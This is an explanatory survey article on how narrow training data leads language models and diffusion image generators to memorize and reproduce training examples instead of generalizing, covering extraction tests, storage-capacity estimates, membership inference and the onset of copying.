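# How narrow training data leads models to reproduce their sources instead of generalizing

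## What it means for a model to learn or to store its training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Instead of writing the rules for those predictions, its developers collect a large body of text, the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its predictions fit that text. The model may pick up patterns that also hold for other text, such as how English verbs agree with their subjects. It may also store particular passages that it can reproduce. Generalization is performance on new cases that comes from patterns in the data rather than from any particular training example. Memorization is information in the model about a particular training example, beyond what the general pattern would supply.

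Whether an output comes from learning or from stored training data matters in practice. A model that has memorized someone's phone number can disclose it, and a developer who mistakes recall for skill will see the model fail on unfamiliar cases. Image generators have the same problem. It is most acute when the training data is narrow, such as the works of a single author or a few hundred private messages.

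### How training works

Models handle text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures the prediction error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. If the training text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1, and at certainty it would be zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions (billions of them in a large model), to lower the loss. The loss on this sentence falls whether the model learns more about cats and furniture or stores the sentence itself.

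An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. Over many epochs, the loss on the training text keeps falling. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loss on an unseen string usually falls at first as the model learns the language, then rises as the model begins to memorize other strings.

Developers usually train models in stages. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as next-token prediction on web pages, books and other mostly public documents. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen collection, such as a set of prompts with model answers or one novelist's books.

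Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows high, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This leaves some room to store new passages, but less than full fine-tuning does, and whatever the model stored in W during pretraining is still there.

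### Small, repetitive and uniform data

A dataset can be narrow because it is small, contains many duplicates or lacks diversity, and these three properties have different effects. A collection might contain 10,000 recipes by several hundred cooks, for every kind of dish.

If a developer cuts the training set to only 50 recipes, all different, they need many epochs to bring the loss down, so the model trains on the same 50 texts over and over.

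Suppose the collection has all 10,000 recipes again, but one scone recipe appears 2,000 times because dozens of websites copied it from one another. Although the collection is large and mostly varied, training pushes the model to store almost only that recipe.

For low diversity, take 10,000 recipes that are all for scones, each by a different cook in different words. No text repeats. A model trained on them may write an excellent new scone recipe without having stored any particular one, and then fail completely at soup. So a failure on new cases is not in itself a sign of memorization. (If the recipes grew so alike that only the amount of sugar differed, low diversity would shade into duplication, since near-copies count as copies.)

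Real collections tend to combine these problems. A firm's mailbox, for example, may be small, full of repeated signatures and all about one line of business. The problems also have different remedies. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) credit removing duplicates with reducing verbatim recall and improving generalization. They discuss mixing sources separately, and report that models trained on a careful blend of web text, books, code and scientific articles consistently do better than models trained on one kind of text.

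### The extraction test

Verbatim recall is output that repeats a training passage word for word, or nearly so, at a length that chance cannot explain. It is the most visible form of memorization and the easiest to test, though some researchers instead measure how many bits of information a model holds about its data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the test its common form. Researchers give the model the first k tokens of a training passage (the prefix) and check whether it continues with exactly the tokens that follow (the suffix). If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", that string is extractable with four words of context. The paper's experiments used 50-token suffixes. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that a model reproduces,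 and it depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

Whether a passage counts as extractable depends partly on how tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt always yields the same continuation. Many deployed products instead sample each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different continuations. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example where this matters. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, 50 tokens from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the original for 36 tokens, then chose a different token because the true one ranked second, and the output never returned to the original. By the standard test, this passage is not extractable.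 Yet when the researchers sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the exact passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 17 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of producing this passage.

Prefix length matters at least as much. Thousands of different numbers could follow "My phone number is", but hardly anything could follow 450 tokens of a particular letter except the rest of that letter. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450. Those rates are high because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with duplicated passages. When they drew passages at random, the same model completed the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage about 7% of the time.

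Researchers must also decide what counts as a match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, ran OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. They varied the decoding and the matching rule:

| | Exact match only | Up to five tokens changed, added or dropped |
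|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of a match | 1.42% | 2.57% |

All four cells use the same model and passages, yet the highest rate is four times the lowest. In tests on *The Great Gatsby*, near matches often differed from exact ones only by trivial edits, such as a stray space after a dash. If one study reports an extraction rate of "about 1%" and another reports "about 3%", there may therefore be no difference between the models.

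### Why output alone does not settle the matter

A capable model asked for 4,817 + 2,396 will answer 7,213. Its training data may have contained this exact sum, but more likely the model has learned to add, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about factual questions, where a correct response does not reveal whether the model recalled the answer, reasoned its way to it or guessed. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models can do perfectly without having seen that exact text.

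A licence header is a less obvious case. Many source code files open with the same paragraph of legal boilerplate. Suppose one such file, from an obscure project, was in the training data, and a researcher prompts the model with the header's opening words. If the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly, the result passes the extraction test. But the same paragraph appears in thousands of other training files, so the model would have completed it even without this one. The model has stored the wording of the licence, but possibly nothing specific to the file. Such passages appear regularly in extraction results. Carlini and colleagues found open-source licences among the texts that models of every size reproduced, and Ghosh and colleagues list a Mozilla licence header, alongside a run of consecutive dates, in an appendix on claimed cases of memorization.

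### The unexposed baseline

A test for memorization should compare the model's result with an unexposed baseline, which is the same measurement on a comparable model that never saw the passage. Memorization isn't needed to explain what that second model can also produce, so only what the first model produces beyond the baseline counts as evidence of it.

Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo and GPT-2, two models of similar size, the same prompts from passages in GPT-Neo's training data. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages. GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The comparison is a little rough because both collections came from the internet, so GPT-2 may have trained on some of the same text. If it did, the gap between the models understates the effect of training on the passages.

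*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a cleaner comparison, in which two copies of one partly trained model continue training, one with chosen passages inserted into its data and one without. Any difference in how well the copies recite those passages then comes from the insertion. Counterfactual memorization, a related measure, compares models trained with and without a given example. Both methods require control over training, which outsiders rarely have.

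When no second model is available for comparison, researchers can test the same model on text it was not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When the model had to reproduce a suffix of only 10 tokens, it did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so false positives accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Avoiding such false positives is the reason for the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, which Cooper (2026) calls the field standard in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

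The comparison also distinguishes memorization from copying out of the prompt, which no length rule can do. A chatbot told to "repeat after me" will recite any passage in its prompt, however long. It does this equally well for training text and new text, so the excess is zero and the copying isn't mistaken for memorization.

Good comparison text can be hard to find. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers have to settle for mysteries by other writers. A new book may also quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the unseen text compared with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove the quotations before using it.

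### Learning and storage in the same model

A model can both learn from its training data and store it, sometimes with the same passage. Ghosh and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker each memorize a German paragraph. Both can recite it, but the German speaker relies on grammar and meaning for much of it, while the English speaker has to memorize nearly every letter by rote.

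To measure this, they trained Mistral-7B, an open model, for many epochs on strings from invented grammars whose rules are known exactly. A string counted as memorized once the model's loss on it dropped below the lowest loss a model could reach without training on that string. They estimated this limit from unseen strings of similar frequency, because retraining without each string in turn would have taken too much compute. At the epoch where the model did best on new strings, it had already memorized nearly all the training strings of the less predictable language and a sizable share of those in the more predictable one. Avoiding all memorization would have required stopping training before the model had learned the language as well as it could. Repeated epochs on a small set of strings resemble fine-tuning more than pretraining on the web, so the proportions may not carry over to large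 models.

A model can also memorize a passage without reproducing it in ordinary use. Cooper distinguishes memorization, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A failed extraction test therefore does not show that the model has not memorized a passage, because the prefix may have been too short or the attempts too few.

A model can memorize much more of a text than it is likely to reproduce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B if the model gave it a higher probability than any 50-token stretch of a later book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of it would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Near the bottom of the memorized range, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at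 a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. That passage is safe from leaking, even though the model has stored something of it.

The text around a prefix can affect whether a model reproduces the rest of a stored passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) scored 50,000 web passages on three models, with the prefix alone and then with an unrelated or a related document in front of it. Strongly stored passages remained extractable with the added document, especially when the prefix was long. Passages near the probability cut-off for counting as extractable crossed it in both directions. The added document made more of them unextractable than extractable, but a test on bare prefixes would have missed those that became extractable only with the document. The cut-off was lenient, a probability of about one in nine million for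 a 32-token suffix, so many of these changes would never show in practice. Fine-tuning is a stronger trigger because it changes the model itself. Further training on new text can lead the model to produce passages that it stored in pretraining but had not produced under ordinary prompts.

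## Dataset size against storage capacity in language models

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured, in bits, how much information went into a model and how much a model of a given size can hold. It put capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Extraction tests don't measure either quantity, so they can't show whether a model has room for its training data. The paper was presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*, and several later groups have built on its method.

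### Splitting a model's information about a text

The method is based on compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a program that uses the model's predictions can store that text in about −log₂ p bits. This number is the loss summed over all the tokens, with base-2 logarithms. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The more information a model contains about a text, the fewer bits the text takes.

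Much of that saving comes simply from knowing English. To separate it out, Morris and colleagues bring in a second model, the reference, which stands for the general pattern of the data. Write x for the text, θ̂ for the trained model, θ for the reference, and H(x | …) for the number of bits needed to describe x with the help of whatever follows the bar. Then:

- total information about x = H(x) − H(x | θ̂)
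- unintended memorization = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)
- generalization = total information − unintended memorization

Unintended memorization is therefore the information about a text x that the trained model θ̂ adds to what the reference model θ already provides. The length of a text's shortest possible description cannot be computed, so H(x | θ) is approximated by −log₂ p_θ(x). Someone with both models can use whichever gives the text the higher probability, so the unintended memorization is log₂ (p_θ̂(x) / p_θ(x)), or zero if that is negative.

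Suppose a 64-token paragraph takes 1,024 bits to encode with no model, 250 with the reference model and 190 with the trained model. The trained model has 834 bits of information about the paragraph, of which 60 are unintended memorization and 774 are generalization. If the paragraph contains a ten-digit phone number, which takes 33 bits when the digits are random, the phone number could account for over half of those 60 bits.

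The measured amount of unintended memorization depends on the reference. If the reference had needed only 180 bits, the unintended memorization would be zero, whatever the trained model had stored. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three references. If the reference is uniform guessing, even grammar counts as memorization. Using a general language model excludes grammar, but specialist knowledge, such as how doctors phrase a diagnosis, still counts. Using a model trained in the same way on the other half of the dataset excludes what can be learned from either half, leaving mostly the details of particular records. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with their own baselines, where the stricter of two thresholds dates the memorization of a string to the same epoch or a later one.

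For real text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full data distribution as the reference. That model may predict ordinary prose better than a small model can, so the small model's stored details count only once they outweigh this disadvantage. This probably makes their figures for text too low.

### Random strings and the 3.6-bit figure

Measuring memorization on random strings does not require choosing a reference model. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. The strings are independent, so a model cannot generalize from one to another. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it has stored about that particular string.

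The researchers trained small GPT-type models, the largest with about 20 million parameters, for a million steps each on datasets of increasing size. The total amount of data stored grew in step with the dataset until adding more strings no longer raised it. This maximum is the model's capacity, and it rose in proportion to the number of parameters. Models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Doubling the precision therefore added only 9% to capacity, so most of the extra bits are not used to store data.

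By this measure, a model with one million parameters holds about 3.6 million bits, enough for some 5,100 random strings of 704 bits. If it trains on 10,000 strings instead, the total stays at 3.6 million, so it stores an average of 360 bits per string, about half of each string's 704. If those bits were spread evenly, the probability of each correct token would rise from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 40, which is still too low for the model to recite any of the strings.

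Other measurements of storage capacity vary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports much the same result from the same method. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports less than a third as much, using random strings of 100 binary digits, some of which recurred far more often than others. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), small models memorized random answers to short questions. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the result depended on how often the model saw each fact.

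| | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, in a small pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, in 16-bit and 32-bit models | 3.51 and 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 or 100 times | 2 or 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings repeated very unequally | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short questions | 0.785 |

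These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because each measures how much a model stored under one training procedure, which can be far less than its parameters could hold. When Tan and colleagues stopped training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000, the same model had stored only 3.04 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string only once the model predicted 90% of its digits, so partly stored strings added nothing to their total.

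Basareh and colleagues doubt that capacity grows in proportion to model size at all, and attribute the linear trend to too little training and tuning. They trained one-layer models on random three-part facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, and looked for the narrowest one that got every fact right. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could hold many more.

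But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. In their experiment the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, so the table must store some of the information. A model with 32-bit parameters cannot hold more than 32 bits per parameter, so exponential growth cannot continue in the other layers alone. Their largest dataset also had fewer than 50,000 facts. The result is a good reason to treat 3.6 bits per parameter as specific to the conditions of its measurement, but it is not evidence that large models hold exponentially more.

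### From storing to generalizing

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token stretches of web text, after removing duplicates. While the dataset was small, unintended memorization grew with it, much as it had for random strings, until it reached the model's capacity. Beyond that point, the models stored less about each text. Dividing a fixed capacity among more texts accounts for some of this drop, but it doesn't explain why the models also became better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between them. For example, it can store a rule about English word order once and use it to shorten the description of every text in the set.

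Extraction rates also fell as datasets grew. Given the first 32 tokens of each text, models trained on the smallest datasets completed every training text, while those trained on the largest completed training texts no more often than unseen texts.

In between, performance on new text got worse before it got better. Researchers call this pattern double descent, in which error on unseen data falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model or dataset grows. In these experiments, the second fall began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity.

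Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows why the peak sits there in a case simple enough to calculate. Take a linear model with d = 1,000 parameters and n training examples, whose answers each contain a small random error with standard deviation σ = 0.1. If the true parameters, taken as a vector, have length one, the model's error on new cases, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

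(1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n) for n below d, and σ² / (n/d − 1) for n above d.

| Training examples | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new cases | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With 500 examples, many parameter settings fit the data exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest values, which does little harm to predictions on new examples. With 1,000 examples, only one setting fits exactly. It reproduces every random error in the data, which requires huge parameter values that ruin predictions on new examples. With 2,000 examples, no setting fits them all, so the errors largely average out. A language model near its capacity is in a similar position to the regression with 990 examples, but the comparison is loose because the model's capacity is measured in bits rather than examples.

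If the peak in test loss comes from relying on a single exact fit, averaging several models should remove it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this with image classifiers trained on random labels. Near the peak, a single network had a test loss of 8.66 because it made confident but wrong predictions. The averaged predictions of eight networks, trained with deliberately added random noise, had a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

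*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how large language models improve with size, perhaps because developers stop training early. Developers also tend to use far more text than the model could store. But a model may have enough capacity to store a small fine-tuning dataset many times over.

### Whether one author's works fit

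Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about three million tokens of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing so that it would answer like him. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token needs at most 16 bits, and all of the writing takes up at most 48 million bits. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they can hold about 630 billion bits, roughly 13,000 times as much as the writing requires.

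That figure extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters to one nearly 9,000 times larger, but this hardly matters here. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate in the table, the model could still store the works 1,800 times over. The estimate of 48 million bits is also high, because a model already trained on English needs only a fraction of 16 bits to record the average token of an essay.

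A more serious worry is that pretraining has already filled the model. Tan and colleagues tested this on a far smaller scale. A pretrained model has to unlearn its bias toward ordinary text before it can store a random string. One of theirs needed 1,165 bits to encode a string that uniform guessing encodes in 704. With full fine-tuning, it still reached the 3.95 bits per parameter in the table, as much as a model trained from scratch, so pretraining evidently doesn't take up the capacity permanently.

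However, new material can displace old material. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their strings halfway through training, the model learned the new set faster than it had learned the first, but lost the first. But an author's 48 million bits are less than 0.01% of GPT-3's estimated capacity, so storing them need not displace much of what the model had already learned.

Even a LoRA adapter may have enough capacity to store the dataset. Tan and colleagues measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for such adapters. They estimate that a mid-sized one (rank 16, on a model with seven billion parameters) can store about 80 million bits, which exceeds the author's 48 million. That estimate may be too high for ordinary use. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), adapters trained to tell listed identifiers, such as real ISBNs, from invented ones used far less memory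 than their parameter counts would suggest.

A model fine-tuned on one author will not necessarily copy. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and held back half of the possible problems. Models with ample room to store every training answer often learned the general method right away instead of memorizing. Models did whichever was quicker, which depended partly on their size. Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 20 epochs to memorize random answers that fill 5% of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 epochs for answers that fill half. The same data fills less of a larger model's capacity, so larger models tended to memorize first and generalize later. Prose has no single method to discover, so these epoch counts won't carry over to an author's books. But spare capacity seems to speed up memorization as well as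 make it possible.

A model can memorize a particular text even when its capacity is small relative to its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 252 billion bits, which is less than 0.02 bits per training token, or on average under one bit for a 50-token passage. Yet it memorized over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. Capacity limits how much a model can memorize in total, but doesn't determine how that total is divided among its texts.

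### Membership inference and the average example

Membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, should get harder as each text's share of the capacity shrinks. Morris and colleagues fitted a law to this. Their attack used only the model's loss on a text, on the reasoning that training texts should have a lower one. They scored it by F1, which combines missed members and false alarms into one number, with 1 for perfect guesses and 0.5 for chance. With r for the size of the dataset divided by the capacity of the model, the law is

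F1 = ½ · [1 + c₁ / (1 + e^(−c₂(r + c₃)))], where c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14.

(The paper prints the ratio inverted, but its constants and the limits it describes make sense only with dataset size in the numerator.) F1 is close to 1 when r is small and falls towards 0.5 as r grows.

To test the law on larger models than those it was based on, Morris and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 on datasets for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The actual scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55 for the version with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53 for the one with about 125 million. The predictions were close at both ends and less accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest. For the larger model, 0.55 corresponded to about seven training tokens per parameter. Current models train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and they conclude that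 nobody can reliably tell whether the average text was in such a model's data.

This conclusion depends on the attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one that needs much more compute. To correct for texts that are easy or hard for any model, it compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 other models, some trained on that text and some not. At 20 tokens per parameter, where the law gives practically 0.5, their attack ranked a training text above an unseen one 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. For a model with 44 million parameters, the figure was 62% after one epoch on a full dataset and 74% after two epochs on half of it, with the same total number of training tokens.

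Recognizing that a text was in the training data is also much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts that this attack flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data. The easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Morris and colleagues likewise found membership scores as high as 0.97 for models that reproduced none of the tested texts.

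Their law describes an average, and their results include exceptions. The model memorized texts with rare words most strongly. Nearly all of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the dataset was mostly English, and the model could reproduce one of them whole from a single token. A score of 0.5 for the average text therefore offers little assurance to a person with an unusual name or a rare illness.

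The law does not cover repeated texts, because Morris and colleagues had removed the duplicates. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) sorted passages from GPT-Neo's training data by how often they occurred and by a geometric measure of their complexity. Among passages with fewer than ten copies, the models recited simple ones, such as privacy-policy boilerplate, more often than complex ones. Among passages with hundreds of copies, complexity made almost no difference. The result for passages with few copies need not contradict the finding on rare words, which ranked texts by how many bits the model stored about them, not by how often it recited them.

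## Image generators trained on few or many pictures

Image generators are a useful comparison for language models because researchers can derive exactly what a perfect fit to the training pictures would produce, which is only copies of those pictures. A generator that makes new pictures must have fit its training pictures imperfectly, and they disagree about why.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

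Many image generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise. In training, a program adds noise to a picture by changing each pixel's brightness by a random amount, then gives the result to the network, which estimates the original. Training minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the original, averaged over many pictures and over noise levels from faint to strong enough to hide the picture.

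To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network's first estimate of a clean picture is a blur. The program moves the noisy picture part of the way toward that estimate, and the network makes a new estimate from the less noisy picture. These steps repeat, perhaps a few hundred times, until no noise is left.

### Why a perfect fit copies

Suppose the training set has n pictures x₁, …, xₙ, and the network receives a noisy picture y whose noise has standard deviation σ. Any of the n pictures could be the original, but those closer to y are more likely. For bell-curve noise, Bayes' rule gives picture i the probability

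wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two pictures, taken over all pixels. An estimate g then has an expected squared error of Σᵢ wᵢ‖g − xᵢ‖². Its derivative with respect to g is 2Σᵢ wᵢ(g − xᵢ), which is zero when g = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. So the best denoiser for a finite training set returns an average of the training pictures, weighted by their closeness to the noisy input.

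Take two pictures of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1). The formula reduces to tanh(y/σ²), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and gets steeper as the noise falls. Start at σ = 2 with a pixel of 0.60, and halve the noise at each step, which moves the pixel halfway to the current estimate:

| Noise level σ | Noisy pixel | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
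| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The last step removes the remaining noise and leaves the pixel at 1.00, which is the white training picture. Starting at −0.60 would produce black, and only starting at exactly zero would produce grey.

Now suppose that the two pixels were drawn from a population in which every shade of grey is equally common. At σ = 0.25, the right estimate for a noisy pixel of 0.30 is about 0.30, while the perfect fit to the two training pictures gives 1.00. A network that gives the right estimate therefore has a higher training loss than one that copies the training pictures. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call this the central problem for any theory of memorization, since the training objective favours copying. The regression with 500 examples in the previous section could fit its data exactly and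 still predict new cases tolerably, but a diffusion model that fits its data exactly only reproduces its training pictures.

### Two networks trained on different faces

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested how many pictures a network needs before it stops copying. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces and drew pairs of training sets with no face in common. They trained one network on each set, then started both from the same noise.

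When two networks were trained on different sets of 1 to 100 faces, each produced near-exact copies of its own training faces, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000 faces per set, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled any face in either training set.

This agreement is strong evidence of learning. Each network serves as a baseline that never saw the other's training faces, so if one had stored a detail from its own faces, the other could match it only by coincidence. Comparing average error on training and test faces is a weaker check, because two quite different denoisers can have the same average error, but they have to agree at step after step to produce the same face from the same noise.

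The test shows that the output hardly depends on which faces the network trained on, but it doesn't show whether the output is right. Two networks that both turned every input into the same blurry average face would also produce matching outputs. To judge whether the output was right, Kadkhodaie and colleagues relied on the visual quality of the faces, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide.

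Standard quality scores do not reliably detect copying. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored how closely the generated pictures, as a group, matched the training photographs and how closely they matched a separate test set. The two scores stayed almost equal even as the model began copying its training photographs, because a set of copies also resembles other photographs of the same kind.

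A generated picture can also fall between copying and full generalization. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that a model generated repeatedly but that were missing from its training set. One model trained on pictures of clothing kept producing the same shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. Such pictures were most common at training-set sizes where copying was giving way to new pictures. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that models denoise their training pictures better than comparable unseen ones, and that this gap grows with training time and model size and shrinks with more data. A generator that never outputs a copy may therefore still contain information about particular training pictures.

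### When copying starts

Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined networks after training had finished. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, repeated the test with two sets of 2,048 faces and compared the two networks' outputs throughout training. The networks generalized at first, producing nearly identical pictures for a long time. Then their outputs diverged as each began to copy its own training faces.

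One study measured when copying began on CIFAR-10, using a network with about half a billion parameters and between 2,048 and 16,384 training pictures. A generated picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The losses on training and unseen pictures fell together, then diverged at about the time copies appeared. The number of training steps before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. After 262,144 steps, up to 100% of the pictures generated from the smaller sets were copies, compared with 1% for the largest set, even though the network had by then trained on each picture in that set about 2,000 times. When training on the largest set stopped at the onset of copying, none of the generated pictures were copies. A fit to sets of at most 2,048 pictures predicted the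 onset for 16,384 pictures to within 12%.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, independently found the same proportionality, using a smaller network and up to 32,768 grey-scale faces. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training face, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces starts copying before its pictures are good, so there is no safe time to stop training.

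The one-pixel example shows why the delay occurs. At low noise, a copying denoiser has to jump sharply from one training picture to the next, and networks tend to learn smooth functions well before jagged ones. Favero and colleagues add that in a set of n pictures, each contributes only 1/n of the loss, so training pushes the network less strongly to fit the sharp detail around each picture as the set grows. They prove for a simplified kind of model that the time to fit this detail grows at least in proportion to n.

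Repetition could also explain the delay, because at a fixed number of pictures per step (the batch), each picture in a larger set is repeated fewer times. To rule this out, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that after a given number of steps every picture had been repeated equally often, whatever the size of the set. Copying was still delayed in proportion to the size of the set. Favero and colleagues likewise found that copying began after about the same number of steps with small batches as with the full set.

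The CIFAR-10 study by Marion and Wu conflicts with this. They varied the batch size from 16 to 128 pictures, and copying began after proportionally fewer steps as the batch grew, as one would expect if the number of repeats determined when copying starts. The cause of the disagreement is unclear. The range of batch sizes does not explain it, because the comparison by Favero and colleagues also started from small batches.

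Stopping training early prevents copying, but it cannot make up for missing data. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an invented grammar whose rules come in layers, from local to global. Learning all the rules of one such grammar takes roughly 4,000 strings. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced valid new ones well before it copied any, while a model trained on 256 produced valid strings only once it was copying. With a deeper grammar and too few strings, the model learned the local rules but never the global ones. Similarly, an image generator trained on a small set of faces and stopped before it starts copying may produce new faces whose parts don't fit together.

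### Fine-tuned generators and text

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. Favero and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on about two billion pictures, and fine-tuned it on 8,192 more. After 16 passes over the new set, the generated pictures were about as varied as real ones. After 512 passes, their similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled, and some were plain copies.

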